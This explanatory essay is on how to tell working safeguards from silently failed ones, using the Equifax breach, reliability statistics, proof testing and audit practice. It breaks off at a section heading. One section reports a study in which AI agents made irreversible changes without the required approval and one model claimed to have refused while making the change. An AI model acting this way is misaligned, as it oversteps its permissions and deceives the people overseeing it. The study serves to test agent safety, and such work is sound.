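# Safeguards that are never triggered: how to tell a working control from one that has silently failed

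## Why no alerts and no accidents say so little

A control, or safeguard, is anything that people put in place to prevent, stop or report a harmful event. Examples include a relief valve on a boiler, an auditor's second signature, a program that watches a company's network for intruders and a filter on the requests that reach an AI model. Many controls are rarely needed. A sprinkler may hang for thirty years without a fire beneath it. During that time, a working sprinkler and one with a seized valve look the same from the floor, and the log for either one records no activations and no fires, so the person responsible for the sprinkler can't tell from these whether it works.

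Equifax, one of the three large American credit bureaus, had this problem in 2017. It had installed a device to inspect the traffic of its online dispute portal, where people contest errors in their credit reports. Much of that traffic was encrypted, and the device needed a valid digital certificate, an electronic credential with an expiry date, to read it. The certificate expired and nobody replaced it. According to a congressional staff report quoted in a question on the Stack Exchange security forum, *Chain of causality in Equifax breach (expired certificates disabling IPS capabilities)*, the device let traffic through by default when its certificate had expired, and the systems behind it that were meant to detect and block intrusions could not analyse what they received.

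The attackers began taking data on May 13, 2017, and continued for about 76 days. According to *Data Protection* (2018), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), they ran about 9,000 database queries, got into 48 databases besides the portal's own three, and reached personal information on at least 145.5 million people. On July 29 an administrator doing routine checks found the expired certificate and renewed it. Inspection restarted, and the administrator recognised signs of an intrusion, such as system commands running in ways that were not part of normal operations.

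The official accounts disagree about how long the device had been useless. GAO, relying on Equifax officials, puts the expiry about 10 months before the breach, in the summer of 2016. The House Oversight Committee's *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* (2018), which summarises the staff report, gives 19 months. Two and a half months of the gap arise because GAO counted to the start of the theft in May and the committee counted to its discovery at the end of July. Most of the rest comes from the expiry date, which the staff report gives as January 31, 2016, citing documents the committee had obtained. (From then to the discovery is closer to 18 months than 19.) Equifax told the press that the staff report contained "significant inaccuracies", as the insurance trade publication Carrier Management (2018) reported, and GAO did not independently verify the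 company's security controls. The staff report's date is probably the better evidence because it is specific and comes from documents. On either figure, the device had not been working for most of a year before the theft began. Other devices were also at risk, as the House Oversight Committee counted more than 300 expired certificates at Equifax, including 79 for monitoring business-critical domains.

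A demand is an occasion on which a control ought to act, such as each malicious command that crossed the Equifax portal. A silent failure is a loss of function that produces no alarm, error or other sign. A control that has failed silently and would not respond to a demand is blind. Sensitivity is the share of real demands to which a working control responds, and it is seldom 100%. As a second control, Equifax scanned its network for the software flaw that the attackers later used. The scan took place a week after the public warning about the flaw and did not find it on the portal. A clean result like this can come from a broken scanner, a working scanner with less than perfect sensitivity, or a network without the flaw.

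### Four histories behind an empty record

An empty record means that during some period the control raised no alert and nobody noticed any harm. At least four different histories could have produced such a record.

A safeguard may have stayed silent because nothing happened that should have triggered it. GAO's chronology of the Equifax attack starts on March 10, 2017, when unidentified people scanned the company's systems for the flaw. If the certificate lapsed in January 2016, the device had already been blind for more than a year, with no known harm. A working device would have had no real intrusion to report in that time either.

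A lack of alerts and accidents can also mean that the control responded to a demand without recording it. A spring-loaded relief valve can lift overnight, vent some steam and close again. Unless somebody has fitted a counter, the morning shift finds the boiler at normal pressure and no sign that the valve opened.

The Equifax breach between May and July 2017 was a worse case, because the control missed the activity it was meant to catch and the harm went unnoticed. Data theft is easy to overlook because the thief takes a copy and leaves the original in place. The attackers also moved the data out in small increments over standard encrypted web connections, so the transfers resembled ordinary traffic.

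The last possibility is that the control did respond, but its log entry was later lost or changed. A disk fills up, a clean-up script deletes the wrong file, or an intruder edits the log. Equifax was fortunate that its attackers left the logs on the affected systems intact. The company used them to work out which commands the attackers had issued and what they had taken. Those logs had recorded the theft in detail while Equifax's alert log showed nothing.

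Only a missed demand counts directly against the control, and even that is not conclusive, because a working control with a sensitivity of 90% misses one demand in ten. An empty record therefore can't show by itself whether the control works. Its weight as evidence depends on how probable it would be if the control worked and how probable it would be if the control could detect nothing.

### Silence as evidence

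The well-known slogan that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence is false if taken literally. An essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky on the site Read the Sequences gives a short proof. The probability a person assigns to a hypothesis before looking for a sign is a weighted average of the probabilities they would assign after seeing it and after failing to see it. If seeing the sign would raise the probability, failing to see it must lower it. The size of the drop depends on how likely the sign was to appear if the hypothesis were true. Fossils form rarely, so a gap in the fossil record is very weak evidence that no intermediate species existed. People still repeat the slogan because many absences are like that, and they treat a very small effect as no effect.

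Philosophers of science express the same idea by comparing two hypotheses. An observation favours the hypothesis under which it was more probable, and the ratio of the two probabilities, called the likelihood ratio, measures how strongly. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the new odds. If someone thinks a control is nine times as likely to be working as blind, and then sees something three times as probable with a blind control as with a working one, the ratio is one third and the odds that the control is working should fall to three to one.

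People can go wrong when they consider only one of the two probabilities. *Interpreting Null Findings from Trials of Alcohol Brief Interventions* describes this problem in medical research. A trial finds no significant difference between patients who received a short counselling session about their drinking and patients who did not. Under conventional significance testing, that result is equally consistent with an ineffective treatment and an inconclusive trial. If researchers assume the trial was inconclusive when the treatment really does nothing, they may waste years looking for an effect that does not exist. A report of "no incidents detected" is ambiguous in the same way.

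How much can be inferred from an absence of reports depends on coverage. *Missing data as data* gives the example of a city where 99% of residents answer and none reports a burglary, which is better grounds for thinking burglary rare than a city where 10% answer and none does. The article also cites the rule of three, a rule of thumb under which, if an event fails to occur in *n* reports, a 95% confidence interval for its rate runs from zero to 3/*n*. By the same rule, a detector that has faced 300 known demands and missed none probably misses no more than about 1%. But this calculation requires *n*, which a log with no alerts doesn't provide. Over 300 days without alerts, the detector may have faced 300 demands or none. A checked count, which compares the number of cases a control examined with the number it should have examined, provides part of the missing information. For encrypted connections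 to the Equifax portal, the number examined would have been zero.

### How much a quiet year is worth

In a simple model, demands arrive at random, on average *d* a year. A working control catches and logs a share *s* of them, and the demands it catches do no harm. Each demand that gets past a control does visible harm with probability *h*. A working control also raises an average of *f* false alarms a year. A blind control catches nothing and raises no alarms.

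When events arrive at random at a steady average rate, the chance of seeing none over a time *t* is exp(−rate × *t*). With a working control, three kinds of event can break the silence: false alarms at rate *f*, caught demands at rate *s·d*, and missed demands that do visible harm at rate (1 − *s*)·*d·h*. The chance of an empty record is therefore

exp(−[*f* + *s·d* + (1 − *s*)·*d·h*]·*t*).

With a blind control only visible harm can break the silence, and every demand gets through, so the chance is

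exp(−*d·h·t*).

Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio for "working" over "blind":

exp(−[*f* + *s·d*·(1 − *h*)]·*t*).

Nothing inside the square brackets can be negative, so the ratio cannot exceed 1. Under these assumptions, no length of silence is evidence that the control works.

An empty record is at best neutral evidence about whether the control works. It is neutral when *h* = 1 and *f* = 0, meaning that every missed demand does visible harm and the control never gives a false alarm. The ratio is then exactly 1, whether the record covers a week or forty years. Any demand would have produced an alert if the control caught it or an accident if it did not. The empty record therefore shows that no demand came, which has no bearing on whether the control would have met one. Yet people who run such controls tend to find a clean history most reassuring in this case, where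 a precise alarm guards against an unmistakable disaster.

In every other case silence counts against the control. Suppose a control faces two demands a year, has a sensitivity of 0.9 and raises no false alarms, and a missed demand has a one-in-four chance of doing visible harm. One quiet year then gives a likelihood ratio, working to failed, of exp(−1.35), or about 0.26. A manager who began the year 90% confident that the control worked should end it at about 70%. If a working control is also expected to raise four false alarms a year, which is few for most detectors, the ratio falls to exp(−5.35), or about 0.005, and the same manager should end the year at roughly 4%. False alarms are a nuisance, but they are also evidence that the control is working, and an engineer who eliminates them loses that evidence.

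The ratio combines two opposing pieces of evidence. The absence of harm favours a working control by a factor of exp(*s·h·d·t*), while the absence of alerts favours a blind one by a factor of exp([*f* + *s·d*]·*t*). Since *h* cannot exceed 1, the second factor is always at least as large as the first. In the example without false alarms, a year free of harm multiplies the odds that the control works by about 1.6, while a year free of alerts divides them by about 6. The manager who points to the clean safety record is citing real evidence but leaving out the stronger evidence from the missing alerts.

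Some controls, like the relief valve without a counter, never log interventions, so a lack of alerts is no evidence of whether they work. The only evidence is the absence of harm. It favours "working" over "failed" by a factor of exp(s·h·d·t), which is usually small. With one demand every ten years on average (d = 0.1), a sensitivity of 0.9 (s = 0.9) and visible harm from every missed demand (h = 1), ten years without an accident give a ratio of about 2.5. Reaching 20 to 1 would take about 33 years. If only a quarter of missed demands did visible harm, the ratio after ten years would be only 1.25.

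Many real logs fall somewhere in between because they lose some of the control's alerts. If only a share *k* of alerts is recorded, the ratio becomes exp([*s·h·d* − *k·*(*f* + *s·d*)]·*t*). Without false alarms, silence counts against the control if *k* is greater than *h*, meaning that an alert is more likely to be recorded than a missed demand is to do visible harm, and in its favour if *k* is less than *h*. Two people can therefore correctly draw opposite conclusions from the same quiet year because one trusts the log and the other does not.

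Under the model, the lack of alerts from Equifax's device was a sign that it had failed. Suppose, for illustration, that the device would have raised one false alarm a month when working. Nineteen months without one would then give a ratio below one in 100 million. In a comment reproduced by Tech Monitor, the security researcher Kevin Beaumont said that 67 of Equifax's web applications could have generated no intrusion alerts for almost two years, and that an organisation receiving no alerts needs a process to notice and fix this. Someone has to check each source of alerts separately, because in a pooled feed the alerts from working detectors hide the absence of alerts from a failed one.

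A weak ratio may still be worth acting on. Matthew Brewer, writing on the philosophy of geology, argues that scientists are right to treat missing evidence as evidence of absence, partly because this gives them a scaffold for investigating the auxiliary hypotheses on which the inference depends. The same reasoning applies to controls. If a quiet month makes an engineer suspect a fault, they can check specific things, such as the certificate, the alert feed and the free space on the log server, and most of these checks take minutes.

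### Where the model can mislead

The formula assumes that demands arrive at the same rate whether or not the control works. That is reasonable for boilers but often wrong in security, where a visible guard deters thieves, and attackers may come more often if they learn that a detector has failed. If a working control deters most attackers, a lack of alerts is weaker evidence of failure than the formula implies, and can even be evidence that the control works.

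The formula also assumes that the control was in one state for the whole period, but controls that fail silently usually worked at some earlier point. If alerts were regular and then stopped, the ratio applies only to the period after they stopped, because alerts from before a failure are not evidence about what came after it. A control can also fail only in part. The lapsed certificate at Equifax stopped the inspection of encrypted traffic, and a detector that has lost one kind of input can still raise alerts about the others.

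The largest simplification is assuming that the rates are known. In practice, the demand rate *d* is often unknown, and a long silence is partly evidence that there was little to catch. Suppose demands are equally likely to come at two a year or not at all. The ratio for a quiet year then rises from 0.26 to about 0.72. With four false alarms a year, the ratio is still only about 0.013, because false alarms arrive whether or not anyone attacks. In the neutral case, where every missed demand does visible harm and there are no false alarms, the ratio stays at 1 whatever the demand rate.

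These corrections change how strongly silence counts as evidence, and sometimes in which direction, but the owner of a quiet control still needs other evidence that it works. There are four main views on where to find it. Some people argue that years of quiet operation do support a control, provided that someone counts the demands it met successfully. Others prefer to create demands on purpose, either in a proof test, which is a scheduled test meant to reveal silent failures in a control that seldom acts, or through a planted case, an artificial demand put among real ones to see whether the control catches it. Some designers would rather build controls that report their own failure, for instance by sending a heartbeat, a regular signal whose absence raises an alarm. Others propose to measure what a control absorbs, by tracking the disturbances that would push the system off course if nothing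 opposed them and checking that the control's activity rises and falls to match.

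## The case for trusting a long quiet record

Reliability statisticians assess a quiet record by counting demands, the occasions when the control needed to act. A log of 3,000 demands, all met, is much stronger evidence that the control works than a log without alerts. A single genuine catch shows that the control had not failed completely that day, and a long run of catches limits how often it can be failing.

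Operating history also has an advantage over any designed test because the demands are real. They include combinations of events that nobody thought of, and they exercise the whole chain from sensor to valve. Some products have earned trust this way. The Bell telephone switches in the United States reportedly met a requirement of at most three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990, as Littlewood and Strigini noted in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993). That figure came from very many copies in daily use, and no laboratory trial could have established it.

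### The rule of three

Suppose a control fails on each demand with the same unknown probability *p*, and the outcome of one demand has no effect on the next. The chance of meeting *n* demands in a row is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find a 95% upper bound, a statistician looks for the value of *p* at which so clean a run would be a one-in-twenty event:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n*·ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. A control with a higher failure probability would produce a clean run this long less than 5% of the time. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/*n*.

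Showing with 95% confidence that a control fails on no more than 1% of demands takes about 300 demands without a failure, and lowering that bound to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) tabulate these figures for safety software in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*. With no demands, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)⁰, which equals 1 whatever the probability of failure per demand, *p*, so the bound stays at 100%.

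The bound depends on the number of demands, not the years in service. Suppose a company owns 100 sprinklers, and each has faced one fire in thirty years and put it out. The company has 3,000 sprinkler-years of experience but only 100 demands, so the bound is 3%. Using sprinkler-years instead of demands would give 0.1%, which is thirty times too low.

Bayesian statisticians start from a prior, a spread of belief about *p* before seeing any data. A uniform prior treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After *n* successes, the spread has density (*n* + 1)(1 − *p*)ⁿ. Its average, which is also the probability that the next demand fails, is 1/(*n* + 2). Littlewood and Strigini use the corresponding probability of success, (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), to argue that a development method's past successes offer only limited reassurance about its next product, because *n* is usually small.

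A more confident engineer might start as if the control had already worked on 98 demands. The same formula then gives 1/(*n* + 100). The table compares the two starting points with the exact 95% bound.

| Demands met, no failures | 95% upper bound on *p* | Chance that the next demand fails, uniform prior | Same, confident prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% | 1% |
| 1 | 95% | 33% | 0.99% |
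| 5 | 45% | 14% | 0.95% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 0.33% | 0.25% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.0033% | 0.0033% |

After five demands, the two estimates still differ by a factor of 15. The confident engineer's estimate has fallen only from 1% to 0.95%, so it still comes almost entirely from the prior. After 30,000 demands, the prior hardly matters for either person.

### One clean run of an AI agent

An AI agent with permission to change a company's records is well suited to comparing one demand on a control with many, because an experimenter can reset the database and repeat the task. The control here is the agent's own restraint, and each run is a demand on it. *No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) reports 2,128 such runs, with nine models from six families and 20 tasks in simulated customer-service and IT-support systems. Every run started from a fresh database. Afterwards a program compared the final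 state with the starting state, and it counted damage only if the agent had made an irreversible change outside its task. In the main task, a change needed approval from a review board, and the agent was supposed to stop and wait.

All six families did damage on the main task in some runs, but no pairing of model and task produced damage in every run. Across the 13 damaging pairings in the development set, an average of 80% of runs did no damage. Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model in the study, did damage in 5 of its 32 runs on the approval task. An auditor who ran that task once would have had an 84% chance of seeing no damage, and would have needed about 18 runs to bring that chance below 5%.

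Khurdi wrote the tasks so that damage would be frequent but not certain, and calibrated them on the same four models that supplied the 80% figure, so that figure is not an estimate for ordinary office work. Three models held back for confirmation gave 57.5%, but from only five pairings, fewer than the minimum of eight that Khurdi had set in advance. A single run is weak evidence whatever these numbers are, because one success leaves the upper bound at 95% for any control.

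Khurdi concludes that audits before deployment cannot certify an agent of this kind, and that safeguards should act on every run, at the moment the agent commits a change. The recommendation about safeguards seems sensible, but the claim about audits is too strong if auditors can repeat their runs. Three hundred clean runs would support the same 1% bound for an agent as for a valve, if the agent's real tasks resemble the ones in the audit. Whether 1% is good enough depends on how many irreversible changes the agent will make.

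### Proven in use

Industry has turned this reasoning into a formal procedure. IEC 61508, the international standard for electrical and electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with its own maximum failure rate. Manufacturers usually comply by following a prescribed development process. If a product was developed without that process but has run for a long time, its manufacturer can instead claim that it is "proven in use".

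The tables behind such claims are the rule of three in other units. *The Math Behind Proven in Use*, a post by an engineer at the chipmaker Analog Devices, works through an example for SIL 2. To show at 95% confidence that a device fails dangerously less than once in 10 million hours, its owner needs 30 million hours of operation without a failure. The equivalent standard for cars accepts 70% confidence, so 12 million hours would be enough for the same failure rate.

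Many safeguards act less than once a year, and for these the standard's table counts demands. According to Analog Devices, the standard converts hours to demands by assuming one demand a year and rounding the year up to 10,000 hours, so 30 million hours correspond to 3,000 demands. (The post prints 30,000, which looks like a slip.) But one demand a year is the highest rate in this category. A control that faces one every ten years would have met about 300 demands in that time, and its bound would be ten times looser than the one calculated from 3,000.

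A valid proven-in-use claim requires more than operating hours. The 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023), guidance from an industry group, lists the minimum evidence, including a formal system for collecting failure data that separates safe failures from dangerous ones, proof that the old and new applications are clearly comparable, and a history of firmware revisions. The group calls the requirements "very demanding" and warns users to read them closely before choosing this approach.

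For software, the IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2016) confined such claims to SIL 1 and SIL 2, the two least demanding levels. The third edition goes further, with new requirements for the software equivalents of levels 3 and 4, according to Genorma's *IEC 61508-3 ED3*, an entry in an online catalogue of standards. Voting on the part of the standard that contains the tables closed on November 13, 2026, according to Genorma's *IEC 61508-7 ED3*. At level 4, a control that acts on demand must fail less than once in 10,000 demands. Showing this with 95% confidence would take 30,000 demands, or thirty years of operation for 1,000 devices that each face one demand a year.

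### Very low failure rates

For the most critical systems, the required record is longer than anyone can collect. A widely quoted requirement for civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one-in-ten chance of such a failure over thirty years.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), calculated how long it would take to test a system that is allowed to fail with a probability of no more than one in a billion during a ten-hour flight. Its mean time to failure must be about 10 billion hours, so someone testing a single copy should expect to wait about 1.14 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, the wait would still be 114 years.

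Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar limit using Bayesian reasoning. An observer who starts with no knowledge of a system and sees it run for *t* hours without failing should give even odds that it will last another *t*. Giving even odds on another billion hours therefore requires a billion hours of observation without failure. A strong prior belief can make up for a shorter record, but then the conclusion comes almost entirely from that belief. Someone who needs a median life of a million hours and can test for only a thousand essentially has to believe in the million before testing begins.

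This problem is less severe for many quiet controls. Butler and Finelli were mainly concerned with flight software, which handles ten or more inputs a second. They also calculated that if a system receives one input a month and a tester can run each input in a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough for the same one-in-a-billion requirement. They added that slow systems usually take longer to process each input, and that someone must check every answer. This shortcut also depends on artificial demands. A control that acts once a month meets only 360 real demands in thirty years, which gives a bound of about 0.8%.

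Looking back at their earlier paper in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) noted that cheap computing had made very large simulated tests feasible. The doubt then becomes whether the test equipment can detect a failure. They also objected that other writers had attributed to them a fixed limit on the reliability that can be demonstrated, often 1 failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. They had never proposed one, because the limit depends on the system and on how much evidence someone has the resources to collect.

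Because so much depends on the prior, an assessor needs a defensible way to choose it. Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and colleagues have worked on a method for this called conservative Bayesian inference. Assessors rarely hold a complete prior, but they may have good grounds for a partial belief, such as 90% confidence that a control fails on at most 1 in 10,000 demands. The method searches all the priors that fit the partial belief and uses the one that gives the most pessimistic result, as *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains for self-driving vehicles.

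In a simple case the worst prior is easy to find. Say the assessor is confident to degree *θ* that *p* is at most *ε*, and wants to show that *p* is at most a looser limit *b*. The worst prior puts the whole of *θ* exactly at *ε*, where a good control has the smallest chance of a clean record. It puts everything else just above *b*, where an unacceptable control has the largest. After *n* demands without failure, confidence that the control meets the limit is at least

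*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ / [*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *b*)ⁿ].

With *θ* = 0.9, *ε* = 1 in 10,000 and *b* = 1 in 1,000, the assessor needs about 830 clean demands to reach 95% confidence, compared with 3,000 under the rule of three. An assessor who starts at 50% needs about 3,270, so weak prior evidence doesn't reduce the number needed under these pessimistic assumptions. For the aircraft requirement, even someone who starts 90% confident of a rate ten times better than required would need about 830 million hours, or 95,000 years, without a failure. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), an earlier paper on the method, similarly concludes that it can give enough confidence when requirements are less extreme, but only if the other evidence justifies very strong prior beliefs.

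### When the control or its surroundings changed

All these calculations assume that *p* stays the same. Ladkin (2013), in *Assessing Critical SW as "Proven in Use"*, invented a case in which it does not. A supplier's 100 temperature sensors in the field have together run the current software for over half a million hours without a dangerous failure. That is more than the 300,000 hours needed for 95% confidence in SIL 1, which allows at most one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. The supplier then has to fit new peripheral chips, and sells the sensor to a plant that has extreme heat and humidity every day.

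In the older plants error conditions were rare, and operators shut down and restarted after each one. In the new plant the chips repeatedly raise four error conditions at once, until the error log's memory overflows. The sensor now fails about every two weeks. The hours in the supplier's record were genuine, but they came from a different device in a different place.

Defenders of operating history reply that the record is evidence only for one version in one environment, and that a competent assessor will insist on this. Ladkin and Littlewood require future inputs to have the same distribution as those in the record, "Not merely similar; but identical." Their example is software with a maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on. If that combination never occurred in the record but occasionally occurs in the new application, the software will fail there despite its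 history.

They cannot see how anyone could demonstrate such a match for a whole operating system. Simple protection functions that return to the same initial state after every demand are much better candidates. The reply therefore works best for the simplest controls. It works badly for an intrusion detector, because attackers choose the inputs and change them once they learn what the detector catches.

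Researchers have also tried to use a safety record after the system has changed. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes extensions of conservative Bayesian inference that count the old version's safe operation as some evidence for the new version's safety. One extension assumes that the change was an improvement. That may be reasonable, but only engineering analysis of the change can support it, because the old record contains no data on the new version.

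A silent failure, such as the expired certificate at Equifax, also changes the control, but without a new version number to mark the change. For a control that can fail this way, the date of the last known catch may matter more than the total number of catches.

### When nobody counted the demands

Claims based on operating history are often stated in years. In *Proposed rewrite of IEC 61508 "proven in use" assessment conditions*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Loebl (2013) recalls reviewing one such claim for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission between 2008 and 2010. A company and its partner wanted to use their software in new power reactors, arguing that it had run for four or five decades without a failure, which gives a length of time but no *n*.

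The obvious remedy is to count demands, but the count must come from a source other than the control. A detector's own log lists the attacks it caught but omits those it missed, both as demands and as failures, so every detector appears to have a perfect record. A pressure recorder on a boiler avoids this problem because it shows each time the pressure passed the level at which the relief valve should have opened, whether or not the valve opened.

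Even an accurate count of demands can overstate the evidence. Three hundred demands from the same fault within a minute may provide little more evidence than one. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, drop the usual assumption of independence. They add a second unknown to the model, the probability that one failure is followed by another, and reason conservatively about both unknowns.

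### When failures went unreported

Ladkin and Littlewood require perfect failure detection, meaning that every failure during the period was seen and recorded, which few organisations could promise. Analog Devices lists several reasons why failures go unrecorded. A backup may cover for the failed part, users may not bother to report a harmless glitch, and some faults disappear before anyone can reproduce them. Units that the manufacturer counts as in service may also be spares sitting in a storeroom. In Ladkin's invented case, the software's logger was the part that failed.

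A record with no failures can still give a bound when some failures go unreported, as long as the share that gets reported is known. Suppose people record a share *r* of failures. Recorded failures then occur at a rate of *r·p* per demand, and a record with none gives a bound on *p* of about 3/(*r·n*). With 300 demands and half of all failures recorded, the bound is 2% instead of 1%. If nobody would have recorded a failure, *r* is zero and the record supports no bound.

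Khurdi's experiment shows how low *r* can be when the checks test the wrong thing. On the approval task, Llama 3.3 70B made the forbidden change in 12 of 16 runs while claiming to have refused. Anyone grading those runs from the transcript would have marked them safe. The simulated system's own checks did little better with the three models held back for confirmation. They tested only whether the agent had reopened an incident and left the change's status alone, and they passed 18 of the 20 damaging runs. That makes *r* 0.1, so 300 runs without reported damage would have supported a bound of 10%, rather than the 1% given by the rule of three.

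## The case for testing every control

When real demands on a control are rare, or nobody has counted them, its owner can test it by creating an artificial one. A technician can lift the float in a tank to see whether the high-level alarm sounds, and an administrator can restore last night's backup onto a spare machine. Process-safety engineers, who work on hazardous plants such as refineries, run such tests on a fixed schedule. Auditors and some operators of large computer systems do their own versions. They all treat a control as unproven until somebody has tested it. Unlike planted cases disguised as real ones, these tests are run by people who know that the demand is artificial.

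A test is usually much stronger evidence than a quiet log because the tester knows that a demand occurred. The manager in the earlier example should have been only about 70% confident in a control after a year without alerts. Suppose the manager now runs a test with 90% coverage, meaning that it would reveal 90% of possible silent failures. A working control will almost certainly pass, while one that has silently failed will pass about one time in ten. A pass therefore multiplies the odds that the control works by about ten and raises the manager's confidence to 96%.

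### The proof test

Process engineers call their scheduled test a proof test. Green (2016), in *Proof testing*, says its purpose is to detect "dangerous hidden failures". "Dangerous" means that the failure would stop the control from acting when needed. If a control instead acts when it shouldn't, such as a trip that shuts down the plant for no reason, the failure is obvious at once and needs no test. According to *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, the probability that a hidden failure has occurred keeps rising until someone finds and repairs it.

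The arithmetic is short. Suppose dangerous undetected failures occur at a steady rate *λ*, and a test every *T* years finds any failure, which technicians repair immediately. At a time *t* after a test, the chance that the control has failed is 1 − exp(−*λt*), which is close to *λt* when that number is small. The chance climbs from zero just after one test to about *λT* just before the next, so its average is about

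*λT*/2.

Engineers call this average the probability of failure on demand. You can also derive it by noting that, on average, failures happen halfway between tests and stay hidden for *T*/2 years.

A control with *λ* = 0.02 per year fails dangerously about once in 50 years. Its average probability of failure on demand is 0.01 if it is tested yearly and 0.05 if it is tested every five years. The control fails equally often on either schedule, but yearly tests reveal failures sooner. If a sprinkler with the same failure rate went untested for thirty years, there would be about a 45% chance that it no longer worked.

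Tests must also be more frequent than real demands, or a demand will usually expose a failure before a test does. HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example* gives the rule of thumb that the demand rate multiplied by the test interval should be much less than 1. The interval matters most for simple controls that do little continuous self-checking. HSE describes their integrity as "critically dependent upon the proof test interval".

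### Failures that the test cannot reveal

The formula *λT*/2 assumes that the test reveals every dangerous failure. If it reveals only a share *c* of them, the rest stay hidden until someone replaces or overhauls the control, after *L* years. The average then has two parts:

*cλT*/2 + (1 − *c*)*λL*/2.

With *λ* = 0.02, yearly tests, 90% coverage and a service life of 20 years, the first part is 0.009 and the second is 0.02. The total is 0.029, nearly three times the figure for a perfect test. More than two thirds of it comes from failures that the test cannot reveal. A company with 100 such controls, each facing a demand every ten years, should expect an unmet demand about every three and a half years, rather than every ten years as the formula for a perfect test predicts.

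The table gives the average probability of failure on demand for other schedules, with the same failure rate and service life.

| Test interval | 100% coverage | 99% coverage | 90% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five years | 0.050 | 0.052 | 0.065 |
| One year | 0.010 | 0.012 | 0.029 |
| One month | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.021 |

At 90% coverage, switching from yearly to monthly tests takes twelve times as much work and only lowers the figure from 0.029 to 0.021. Raising the yearly test's coverage to 99% lowers the figure to 0.012.

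HSE's worked example follows the same pattern. It concerns a valve that must close in an emergency, with invented failure rates that total 0.016 a year. Technicians can test the valve by closing it fully only when the plant shuts down, every four years. With that test alone, the average probability that the valve fails when needed is 0.032. Between shutdowns, technicians can move the valve part of the way, which shows that it is not stuck and that its solenoid works. Doing this every three months reduces the probability to 0.015. But partial tests reveal only 0.009 of the 0.016 failures a year. The remaining 0.007 contribute 0.014 to the probability however often technicians repeat the partial tests, so even hourly tests would reduce it only to about 0.014.

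The largest entry in HSE's list of the valve's failure modes is "other unknown failures", at 0.006 a year. Any coverage figure is therefore partly a guess about failures nobody has identified. Plant operators could check that guess by taking apart old controls when they replace them and counting the faults earlier tests had missed.

Coverage is sometimes low for reasons other than carelessness. HSE's guidance lists components that a test would destroy, such as canisters of explosion-suppressing powder, components that technicians cannot test while the plant is running, and components that would expose them to high pressure or toxic material during a test. Sometimes the test method is too weak. For example, if either of two sensors can trip an alarm, a test of the pair will pass even if one sensor is dead.

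### How auditors test operation

Auditors distinguish a control's design from its operation. Unified Compliance's *Determine if the audit assertion's in scope controls are reasonable* quotes a guide from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants on auditing the security of service companies. A control is deficient in design if it would not reduce a risk enough. It is deficient in operation if it is well designed but doesn't work as designed, or if the person who performs it lacks the authority or competence to do so. A rule that two people must approve every payment may be well designed, but it fails in operation once one of them gives the other their password.

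The same distinction separates two kinds of audit report. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of American listed companies, describes both kinds for service companies in its *AS 2601*. The narrower kind covers whether controls were suitably designed and in place on a specific date. The fuller kind adds tests of whether they worked well enough over a period to provide "reasonable, but not absolute, assurance". SOC 2 reports, which technology companies commission to reassure customers about security, come in the same two forms, and the fuller one is called Type 2.

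A test of operation in a Type 2 report can be much weaker than a proof test. ANS's *Type 2 SOC 2* (2025), on a British cloud-hosting company, includes a test of whether the company's intrusion-detection system alerts staff. The auditor inspected the system's settings, an extract from its log and an example alert, and noted no exceptions. The test did not include simulating an attack to see whether the system raised an alert. ANS also hires outsiders to try to break in once a year, which is closer to a proof test. But the auditor used their results to confirm that the exercise happened and that ANS dealt with the weaknesses, and the entry doesn't cover whether the detection system noticed the intruders.

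The accountancy firm KPMG's *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) calls relying on this kind of evidence the "test of one" fallacy. KPMG argues that a single security alert proves that a tool was in use and producing alerts, but is little evidence of whether staff dealt with alerts consistently over the whole period. KPMG sells more thorough audits, so it has an interest in making this point, but the point is statistically sound because a single success puts almost no limit on the probability of failure.

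Inspection can still find some silent failures. ANS's auditor also looked at the company's digital certificates, and anyone who had checked the certificate on Equifax's inspection device would have seen that it had expired.

Some controls have no occasion to act during the audit period. The *SOC 2 Type II Report* (2025) for minware, a company that analyses the work of software teams, shows how auditors handle this under AICPA standards. The auditors wrote that they had not tested the effectiveness of certain controls under a criterion on removing data from equipment before disposal, because nothing had happened during the year that called for them. In the formal opinion just below, they nevertheless concluded that "the controls stated in the description operated effectively throughout the period", without repeating the exception.

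The disclosure is honest, but a customer who reads only the opinion will miss it. A process engineer would probably ask why nobody had wiped an old laptop and then tried to recover the files. Audit practice seems to give such rehearsals little credit. Strike Graph's *Attestation of non-occurrence*, a help page from a seller of compliance software, describes a company that has written procedures for a data breach and may have practised them. If no breach has occurred, the company has no sample to give the auditor, who may report being unable to test the control. The company can file a statement that nothing happened. A well-run rehearsal would be better evidence for a control like this than the statement.

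### Breaking running computer systems on purpose

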